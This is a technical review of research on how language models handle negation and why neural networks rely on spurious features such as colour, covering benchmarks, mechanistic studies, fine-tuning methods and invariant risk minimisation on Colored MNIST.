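The main test had 120 sets of rules, and logic software worked out the right answer under each reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly once the prompt named the reading. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 98% to 100% on three readings and 81% on the well-founded one, where it tended to answer "false" when the right answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 31% and 74%. They also changed their answers in more than half of cases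 when the same rules appeared in a different order, compared with 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on these puzzles, yet it repeated its original answer in about 40% of the cases that Yoon and colleagues tested. Among other differences, the puzzles define the word "not", make it the point of the exercise and suit step-by-step working, whereas a question about the capital of Spain can be answered from memory in one word. The perfect scores rule out a general inability to apply negation. However, the puzzles use artificial rules at a single level of difficulty, so the scores don't show how reliably the model takes account of an unexpected "not" in an ordinary request.

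### Moral questions with and without "not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and has the chance to rob a store. A model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the robbery.

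By this measure, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". The rates were 25% and 34% for American commercial models, and 37% and 21% for a group of mostly commercial Chinese models. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit with the same four wordings and scoring, reports 29% and 80% for open models. The paper suggests these models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

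An endorsement rate of 77% under "should not" means that the small models agreed with the negated statement 23% of the time, close to the 24% for the affirmative statement. They disagreed with roughly three-quarters of the statements under either phrasing. The models could produce this pattern without approving of robbery, either by ignoring "not" or by habitually answering "disagree".

Neither explanation fits the dilemma of a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent with each other, although Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the negation here.

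To check the scoring, two people read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that had been scored as endorsements, 39 were not genuine, and in 25 of those the model's explanation opposed the action. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, human readers found genuine endorsement in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not" across all models. The large rise among small models therefore comes partly from forcing models to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Relying on the one-word verdict is still a problem, because it contradicted the explanation in 13% of the responses that people read.

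The audit also includes one of the few direct comparisons of a model with and without reasoning. Elkins and Chun measured how far each model's endorsement rate moved across four wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and two of the four wordings changed more than the negation. Still, it suggests that testing models without reasoning can overstate how often they make mistakes with it.

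### What happens inside the models

Knowing how a model computes its answer could help explain why it repeats "Madrid". A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between words, and artificial neurons then transform the information at each word. Researchers can change one component and see whether the answer changes.

Yoon and colleagues did this mainly with the 12-billion-weight Gemma. In their account, a negation changes the answer in three stages:

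1. In early layers, information about the negation passes to the words that say what kind of answer is wanted, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, the information reaches the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. It shifts the model's internal state there in a similar direction whatever the question is about.
3. In later layers, heads that normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain". Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities. Certain neurons then promote a favoured city, such as Paris.

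Psychologists have proposed that people understand a negation by first retrieving the original meaning and then using it to decide what to exclude. The model works differently because its default answer doesn't reliably depend on which answer it must avoid. It can repeat "Madrid" if it suppresses that answer too weakly, or output "Paris" when the question is about France.

The evidence for the shared shift in stage 2 is strongest for Gemma. Yoon and colleagues measured how often each model's answer matched the original one after they subtracted the average shift from its state. In one comparison, the rate rose from 4.6% to 41.8% in the 12-billion-weight Gemma and from 13.8% to 40.1% in the smaller one. It rose only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen and stayed at about 20% in Llama. The intervention on Llama didn't use the layer where it worked best, but subtracting a single direction doesn't have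 the same effect in every model.

When the model wrongly repeated an answer, the same changes were weaker. When the model succeeded, negation cut one head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, the same head's attention started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after the negation. Yoon and colleagues tried to correct the failures by strengthening these changes. Blocking what the selected heads drew from such words reduced repetition only from 100% to 94.9%, while doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced it to 58.6%. Weak promotion of an alternative therefore seems to matter at least as much as weak suppression of the old answer.

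In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong ending for 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the right ending higher in 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one.

The models did not ignore the negation, even though they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding negation moved the scores towards the right ending in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shortfall to attention heads in the later layers that act as shortcuts, promoting words that usually go together, so that "An animal that cannot fly is a" leads to "bird". When the researchers stopped the later heads from drawing information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts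 rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for the intervention after seeing the results.

Training checkpoints of OLMo 2 support the idea of a learned bias. Their accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept it near 50%.

In the first account, the process that handles negation is too weak, and in the second, a separate process overrides it. The two are compatible, since a strongly supported original answer would win under either. They differ more on how negation works when it succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found that the relevant layers promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed the original idea in just over 30%. They conclude that the model mainly constructs a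 new meaning. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which a model could represent as a concept, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world.

### Training models on negation

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues designed a method that requires a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. It uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word.

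Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original question gives Madrid a logit of 10 and Paris 6. Adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". The negation has moved Madrid by −2 and Paris by +1. The method multiplies this movement by a factor β:

Madrid: 10 − 2β  Paris: 6 + β

It then picks the smallest β of at least 1 that puts an alternative ahead by a set fraction of the original lead. The original lead was 4, so if the fraction is one half, Paris must lead by 2. This requires β = 2 and gives target logits of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. Training moves the model towards these targets and penalises changes to its answers to ordinary questions.

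Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-weight Gemma in this way on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested it on all six benchmarks. They compared this training with three standard methods: fine-tuning on example answers, unlikelihood training (which lowers the probability of unwanted answers) and preference optimisation (which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another). In the table, "variety" is the percentage of answers that differ from the most common answer to that type of question.

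| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five | Right kind, other five | Variety, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Confidence-based method | 96.6 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Example answers | 96.8 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 100.0 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Every method stopped most repetition, but some did so in unhelpful ways. Preference optimisation nearly eliminated repetition, but almost half of its new answers on the other benchmarks were of the wrong kind. The model trained on example answers came to rely on a few common answers. When the original answer was one of these, the model changed it in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training. The confidence-based method avoided both problems and barely affected general ability, with the average score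 on four standard tests falling from 78.0 to 77.7.

The confidence-based method is said to have changed 40.2% of answers when the favourite matched the original and 67.1% when it did not. An overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts, so these figures are incompatible with the overall rate of 85.0% unless they describe a different set of questions. The method's advantage over training on example answers is therefore less certain for these difficult cases.

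Training on pairs of sentences and their negations also helped in the multiple-choice test by So and colleagues, though the measured benefit depended on how the model's answer was obtained. With 3,772 pairs, Llama's error rate fell from 53.6% to 22.9% when they scored each candidate sentence by its probability. When the model had to choose a lettered option instead, the error rate fell only from 46.2% to 35.6%. Putting five examples in the prompt, without this training, gave a slightly lower error rate of 33.2%.

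### Questions about images

Six of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested also accept images, and these models answered questions about pictures, such as "What is not the color of the clean shirt?". The percentages of changed answers below are averaged separately over the two image benchmarks and the four text benchmarks.

| Model | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39 | 39 |
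| Gemma 3 12B | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 71 |

Adding an image did not make repetition more common, and five of the six models did better on image questions. This doesn't show that images help, because the two sets of questions differ. Many of the image questions ask about colours, and it may be easier to name another colour than another person in an invented family tree.

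CLIP and similar models convert an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measure how well the lists match, instead of writing answers. A search tool can use this score to find photographs that fit a description. In 2025, Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues introduced NegBench, which tests how such models handle negation. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. Yoon and colleagues cite the paper, along with a 2024 study of CLIP, as evidence that these models struggle to distinguish negated descriptions.

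Models that learn meanings from context can be expected to struggle with negation. As So and colleagues point out, "good" and "not good" appear in similar contexts, so these models tend to represent them similarly. Training on captions probably makes the problem worse. If CLIP's training captions contain as few negations as the captions in SNLI, its training did little to teach it that "a street with no cars" should match an empty street better than a busy one.

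### Which of these failures involve a distribution shift?

To attribute a failure to distribution shift, we have to compare the test data with the model's training data, which the developers of most large models don't publish. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the fine-tuning experiments, where the added training data are known.

The confidence-based method shows little sign of harm from distribution shift. The share of answers Gemma changed was lower on the other five benchmarks than on PopQA, by 11.2 percentage points before training on PopQA and 11.6 points after. Since most of the gap existed before training, the other questions were probably harder.

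Bao and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on their logic puzzles. On puzzles told as stories, as in the training data, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 18 to 40 out of 44. On the same puzzles in abstract wording, a covariate shift from the training data, the number fell from 30 to 28. The result resembles that of the earlier experiment, in which a classifier learned to ignore "and false is not true" but not "green is not red".

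For the untrained models, a shift is plausible but unmeasured. Questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are surely much rarer in ordinary text than the same questions without "not", which would make them another case of covariate shift. The prompts about animals that cannot fly look more like correlation shift, because words about animals and flying usually appear near "bird", and the negation makes that association misleading. Confirming this would require counting how often the words occur together in the training text, with and without a negation. This is possible for OLMo, because its developers publish its training data.

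The other tests mainly show that models lack an ability or use it unreliably. When Llama mistakes a partial negation for a full one, it fails at a task whose rules are in the prompt, which is clear without a comparison to familiar examples. The same is true of the open models that gave different answers when Bao and colleagues reordered the rules. The moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so they can reveal inconsistency but not a loss of accuracy after a shift.

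## Why do networks rely on colour or on a single word?

To explain why a network relies on a misleading feature, we need to know how well each feature predicted the label in the training data. Researchers therefore mostly study small networks and datasets whose features they control. They have found several causes, and more than one can affect the same network.

### Noise in the intended feature

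In the original Colored MNIST, colour predicted the noisy labels better than shape did, so any method that minimises training error had good reason to use it. But a classifier can also gain from a spurious feature that is the worse predictor. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe a case with two noisy features. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Suppose, with invented noise levels, that the intended feature equals y plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate classifier divides each feature by its noise variance and takes the sign of the sum:

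x_intended + x_spurious/4

A classifier that uses both the intended and the spurious feature is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses the intended feature alone. If the spurious feature's relationship to the label is reversed in the test data, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 74.9%. If the intended feature had no noise, adding the spurious one would not improve accuracy.

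Label noise has the same effect, because a network that reads every digit correctly still gets the flipped labels wrong. More training data can then make the network rely more on colour, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained small networks to sort digits into low and high, with 15% of the labels flipped. Red meant "high" in half the images and "low" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image, with 50 possible patterns for each half, showed which meaning applied. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The networks relied mainly on shape when the training set was medium-sized, and switched to the strip and the colour when it was large. With noisier labels, they switched at smaller training set sizes.

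### Simplicity bias

A second explanation is simplicity bias. Ordinary training tends to produce networks that use a simple feature even when a complex one predicts the label equally well. This could explain failures on datasets where shape determines every label, which noise can't explain.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with 50,000 training images, each combining an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class.

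Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy on images that combined a digit with a photograph, both of which matched the label. Shah and colleagues then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across images, so that the shuffled part no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits left the networks' answers unrelated to the label. Shuffling the photographs did not affect accuracy and left the networks' scores for each class essentially the same, so the networks weren't using the photographs even as supporting evidence.

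The digit half was slightly more useful than the photograph half. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had to tell cars from trucks by the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using artificial data in which each feature is a single number. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. A simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut-off is enough. A complex feature might alternate between the classes over five bands, which takes four cut-offs.

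Networks trained on one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones used only the simple one, although they learned the complex features well when the simple one was missing. In one test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and each complex feature did so 100% of the time. Small networks scored about 95% on held-out examples and about 50% once the simple feature was shuffled. This preference for simple features, called simplicity bias, can therefore lower accuracy even without a distribution shift.

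The explanation fits coloured digits well. A network can tell red from green by comparing the total brightness of two colour channels, but to recognise a 3 it has to combine many pixels. The explanation is also plausible for negation in NLI, since a network can detect "not" from a single word but has to compare two sentences to detect a contradiction. Shah and colleagues didn't test language, so applying the explanation to NLI is an extrapolation.

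### Later evidence on simplicity bias

One weakness of this research is that "simple" and "feature" have no general definition. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets for this reason. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the test on joined images to all ten digits and all ten kinds of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digits.

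*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same tendency for images that people classify by texture. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes in brightness) even though the many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the label better.

Marty and colleagues agree that the bias exists but argue that its effect depends on the amount of data. In their theory, a network behaves as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels:

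total length = length of the rule + N × average length of a label, given the rule

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and a shape rule takes 5,000. If the colour rule is right 75% of the time, encoding each label takes another 0.81 bits. If the shape rule is always right, the labels need no extra bits. The colour rule then gives the shorter total description up to about 6,000 training examples (4,900/0.81), and the shape rule gives the shorter one after that.

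The rule lengths here are invented, but Marty and colleagues tested networks on digits with these same accuracies for colour and shape. The networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks followed the same pattern on the noise-free Colored MNIST, where test accuracy rose as the training set grew.

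These results count against the view that networks simply ignore complex features. If the theory is right, the networks that relied on the 95% feature might have stopped using it with more data. But Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule from how quickly the same kind of network learned it, so although the theory can predict when a network will switch from colour to shape, it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn.

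The bias also depends on the training method. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds on digits joined to photographs, using a procedure meant to make later networks learn different features. The middle layers of the later networks contained substantially more information about the photographs. The networks could therefore learn the photographs, which were the harder half, but ordinary training did little to make them do so.

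### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a classifier would still use a spurious feature if neither explanation applied. In their tasks, the intended feature is always right and a straight boundary based on it is enough to separate the classes, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way still used the spurious feature, and the researchers identified two reasons.

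The first reason concerns the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. A maximum-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained for long enough with the usual losses moves towards the maximum-margin boundary.

Suppose each digit has one number for shape and one for colour, and the nearest examples with the label +1 are these:

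| Example | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour | 1 | +2 |
| Unusual colour | 4 | −2 |

Examples with the label −1 have the same numbers with the signs reversed. Shape alone is always right, because it is positive for one label and negative for the other. The classifier computes

score = a × shape + b × colour

We can scale the weights a and b so that the smallest score for a +1 example is 1. The margin is then 1/√(a² + b²), so smaller weights mean a larger margin. Using shape alone requires a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a margin of 1. With both features, the smallest possible weights satisfy

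a + 2b = 1 and 4a − 2b = 1

so a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, and the margin is 1/√(0.16 + 0.09) = 2. Using colour doubles the margin, although the classifier didn't need it to label any training example correctly. If a test digit has the less distinctive shape and the unusual colour, its score is 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong.

This happens because the examples in the unusual colour have very distinctive shapes. If their shape value were 1 instead of 4, the best weights would be a = 1 and b = 0, and the classifier would ignore colour. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in shape value between the two groups a geometric skew.

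We should expect such a skew when exceptions are rare, because a small group of digits is less likely to include badly written ones near the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating MNIST digits by shape required larger weights as the number of images grew. The argument depends on this increase, though they didn't prove why it happens. The argument is also consistent with the results on coloured digits, where networks relied more on colour when fewer training images contradicted it.

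A feature's numerical size matters for a similar reason. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents an artificial version of the cows and camels problem in which the numbers describing the animal are 100 times smaller than those describing the background. The animal always determined the label, while the background matched it 95% to 99% of the time. After ordinary training, a linear classifier misclassified 40% to 47% of examples with shuffled backgrounds, almost as many as if it had used the background alone. Using the animal would have required very large weights, which gradient descent reaches slowly.

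### Statistical skew

The second reason is that early training can increase the weight on colour even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores it. Suppose shape and colour are each +1 or −1, shape always equals the label, and colour equals it 90% of the time. The maximum-margin classifier uses only shape. But at the start of training every example has about the same influence, so the colour weight grows about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight.

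Later training reduces the relative importance of colour, but very slowly. For one common type of loss, Nagarajan and colleagues derived the weights at training time t exactly, with p as the share of examples in which colour matches the label:

shape weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

colour weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Training time | Shape weight | Colour weight | Colour weight ÷ shape weight |
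|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |

Training a hundred times longer, from time 100 to time 10,000, only halves the relative weight of colour. None of the original examples is misclassified, because the shape weight is always larger. But a badly written digit with a shape value of 0.2 and a misleading colour would get the wrong label at time 100 and the right one at time 10,000.

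To see whether this affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact duplicates add no new points, so they can't change the geometry. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature.

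Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also conclude that margins aren't the whole explanation. In their analysis of linear networks, features shared by most examples still had a strong influence after training, and the preference for them remained when the margin was controlled. They found similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network and in ResNet-18, a standard image network.

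### Gradient starvation

The order in which a network learns features can make the imbalance worse. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the score in favour of the right label. At the start, m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once colour alone has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example then does very little to teach the network shapes, even though its digit is clearly drawn.

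*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more exact definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In one demonstration, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates of a set of points. After a slight shift made a straight boundary possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even after longer training.

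The paper also tests a remedy that penalises large scores, so that colour can't make the network too confident. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The new network still scored only 9.4% on images with a misleading colour and no digit, which shows that it had learned colour. But it had also learned shape, which now usually outweighed colour.

Starvation can't be the only cause in this case. With the remedy, accuracy on the training images was 70.0%, below the 85% that colour alone would give. The network therefore stopped relying on colour even though colour was the better predictor in training, and the settings that caused this came from tuning on the test environment.

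Gradient starvation might also explain why sentiment classifiers ignore many negations, though the experiments on starvation didn't test this. Words such as "great" or "awful" are enough to classify most reviews correctly, which leaves few examples from which the network can learn how "not" changes the meaning of those words.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar input

Accuracy can fall on inverted digits without any of these causes. MNIST's black background doesn't indicate which digit is shown, and training on MNIST does little to determine how a network classifies black digits on white. Training also does little to determine how it responds to many of the features that make street photographs look different from MNIST. A low score on either kind of image is therefore not evidence that the network relies on a shortcut.

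We can tell the two problems apart by changing one feature of the test images and holding the rest fixed. For a network trained on red and green digits, there are two useful changes:

- Shuffle red and green among the test digits. The colours are still familiar but no longer predict the label, so a fall in accuracy shows that the network relied on colour to predict it.
- Make every digit blue. If accuracy falls now but didn't fall after the shuffle, the network has trouble with an unfamiliar colour.

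Making the digits blue can't separate the two explanations unless researchers also try the shuffle. The shuffle only works for features that vary in the training data, so researchers can't use it on plain MNIST, but they can add variety to the training set instead. Training on correctly labelled inverted digits fixed the failure on inverted test digits, even though there had been no misleading correlation to remove.

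Changing only one feature is harder in a sentence than in an image of a digit. Adding "and false is not true" to a hypothesis also makes it longer and less like the premise, so the test that used this clause needed a control clause without "not".

In the first of two tests with features unrelated to the label, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made it brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by at least about 27 percentage points. When they removed the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. Apparently, the network had been using the channel's information about the object, and the brighter line interfered with it.

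The second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs tinted blue or green at random. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images were green. When all the test images were green, accuracy fell by about 20 points or more, but the drop was smaller when a tenth of the training images were green.

They argue that the second case does involve a hidden spurious feature. In a blue image, subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a slightly dimmer copy of the photograph. In a green image, the same subtraction gives a negative of that copy. A network that uses this difference will therefore do well on the blue images and badly on the green ones.

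We could probably blame almost any failure on a spurious feature after the fact, by looking for some quantity whose meaning changed. For example, we could call "brighter than the background" a spurious feature of MNIST digits, since inverting the images reverses it. It is more useful to test whether shuffling a feature's familiar values lowers accuracy, because the result indicates whether the training data need a weaker correlation or more variety.

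### Are the data or the training method at fault?

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues described shortcuts as a mismatch between the solution that people intend and the one that a network learns. On this view, the network has still met its training objective. For example, it can fit the training labels by naming the colour if colour predicts them as well as the digit does.

Some of the work on causes fits this view less well. *Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, so a network can predict every move by following the arrows. The paper argues that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the problem is the failure to learn chess as well, since the book contains the information needed for both. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise blame the training method for part of the problem, because their classifiers used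 a spurious feature that was sometimes wrong even though the intended feature never was.

Which view is right depends on whether the training data contain exceptions. If the arrows are always correct, the data give even a network that learned both skills no basis for choosing between them when an arrow points to a bad move. Someone would have to specify the goal or supply new examples. But when a few hundred digits have the wrong colour and shape always matches the label, the data favour shape. The same is true of MNLI, where some entailments contain a negation word. In these cases a better training method could, in principle, make more use of the exceptions.

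## What do attempted repairs show about the cause?

Researchers have tried many ways to make networks rely less on misleading features, and each attempt also tests a possible cause of the failure. If accuracy recovers when they change only one thing, such as the network's last layer or the wording of some training texts, that thing was probably part of the problem. The inference is weaker when the repair also used information that ordinary training never had.

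### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that keeps the two training environments separate instead of pooling them. IRM treats a network as two parts, one that turns the image into features and a classifier that turns those features into an answer. IRM requires the same classifier to be the best possible one in every environment.

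Colour can't meet this requirement because a red digit is labelled 1 in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, so the best level of confidence in a prediction from colour differs between them. Shape can meet it because it matches the label 75% of the time in both.

Enforcing the requirement exactly is hard, because the best classifier for each environment changes whenever the features change. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by a single number w = 1 and adds a penalty to the loss:

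Σ over environments e of [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the network's score for an image, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies.

If the labels in Colored MNIST are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the network scores one colour c and the other −c, then the slopes in the two environments are c² − 0.6c and c² − 0.8c. The best single value for the pooled data, c = 0.7, gives slopes of 0.07 and −0.07 and a total penalty of 0.0098λ. When λ is a million, the penalty is 9,800, which is far more than better predictions could reduce the loss. If the network scores by shape instead of colour, the slope is c² − 0.5c in both environments, so c = 0.5 brings the penalty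 to zero.

Networks trained with IRMv1 scored 70.8% in training, about 17 points less than after ordinary training, and 66.9% in testing, about 50 points more. The images and the type of network were the same, so neither can explain the original failure. Training with an objective that used information about which environment each image came from was enough to make the network rely mostly on shape.

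Arjovsky and colleagues proved, for linear models but not for neural networks, that IRM finds rules that hold in new environments. The number of environments their proof requires grows with the size of the model, although two were enough here. They also grant that ordinary training makes good sense when some rule is always right in every environment, since that rule then has the lowest possible error everywhere.

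### A rule that passes the test and still uses colour

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in the practical version of invariant risk minimization by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. Shape is both more accurate and more stable, so a method designed to find invariant predictors should find it easily.

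Let the score be a when shape and colour both point to +1, and b when shape points to +1 but colour points to −1. The scores for the two opposite cases are −a and −b. If colour is wrong with probability β, the slope in that environment is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. Another is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which makes the classifier far more confident when the colour agrees with the shape. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a solution that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all. Adding more environments therefore doesn't rule out the second solution.

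IRMv1 with a very strong penalty chooses, among the rules with zero slope, the one with the lowest training loss. Here that is the rule that uses colour:

| Method | a | b | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
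| Practical IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The colour-based rule avoids the penalty because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.385 when only shape does. The rule gives these cases scores of 0.956, which is slightly too high, and 0.294, which is too low. Enlarging all the scores would therefore worsen the first error and reduce the second. The exact version of IRM would reject this rule, because it compares the average label for each score separately.

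The practical harm is smaller than it looks from the table. In all three rules a and b are positive, so the answer always follows shape and is right 90% of the time, even in the test, and only the confidence is wrong. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. The example proves that the penalty doesn't measure invariance, but it doesn't prove that the penalty usually makes networks worse.

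A more serious objection is that the original experiment used test accuracy to select the IRMv1 network, which someone facing an unknown shift couldn't do. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

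Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss on the original dataset. But the network that looked best on the training environments did notably worse in the test than a rule that always gives a score of zero. They knew of no principled way to choose λ, a problem Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also raised when comparing methods on the DomainBed benchmark. I therefore think the 66.9% is good evidence that the training data contained enough information to reject colour, but weak evidence that IRMv1 would find the right rule unaided.

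### What the environments must be like

IRM can only use differences between environments. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied how much the colour correlation differed between environments while keeping the average correlation at 80%. IRMv1 beat chance in the test once the difference reached 5 percentage points, and with larger differences it came close to the 70.6% accuracy of a network trained on grey digits. With no difference, colour is as stable as shape in training, and no method can determine from the data which of them will fail later.

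They then made shape unstable too, by flipping different shares of the labels in the two environments. When shape's agreement with the label differed by 5 points between environments and colour's by 10, IRMv1 scored 70.4%. When both differed by 10 points, it scored about 50%, and when shape varied more than colour, IRMv1's accuracy fell towards that of ordinary training. The method evidently relies on whichever feature varies less, so it helps only when that is the feature people care about.

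The same approach worked on text. Choe and colleagues took film-review sentences from SST-2, flipped a quarter of the labels and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The marks predicted the labels as colour does in Colored MNIST. On sentences where the link between marks and labels was reversed, a simple classifier that averages word meanings scored 30.4% after ordinary training and 61.4% with IRMv1. A classifier trained without the misleading marks scored 61.5%. This is encouraging for words that act as spurious features, but "not" differs from the punctuation in this task because a classifier can't safely ignore it.

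Environments can also differ too much. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST with three colours and two training environments. In one environment 90% of the labels are 1, and in the other 10% are. The parameter ρ controls how closely colour follows the label within each environment. At ρ = 0.9, about 82% of the images in the first environment are green and about 82% in the second are red. A network can therefore use colour to guess the environment and then give the label most common there.

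This defeats IRM because the method compares how the same feature values relate to the label in different environments. If the network's features for the two environments never overlap, there is nothing to compare. The original Colored MNIST doesn't have this problem, since red and green are about equally common in both environments. Guo and colleagues chose among trained networks using only the training environments, and report these test accuracies:

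| Training | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
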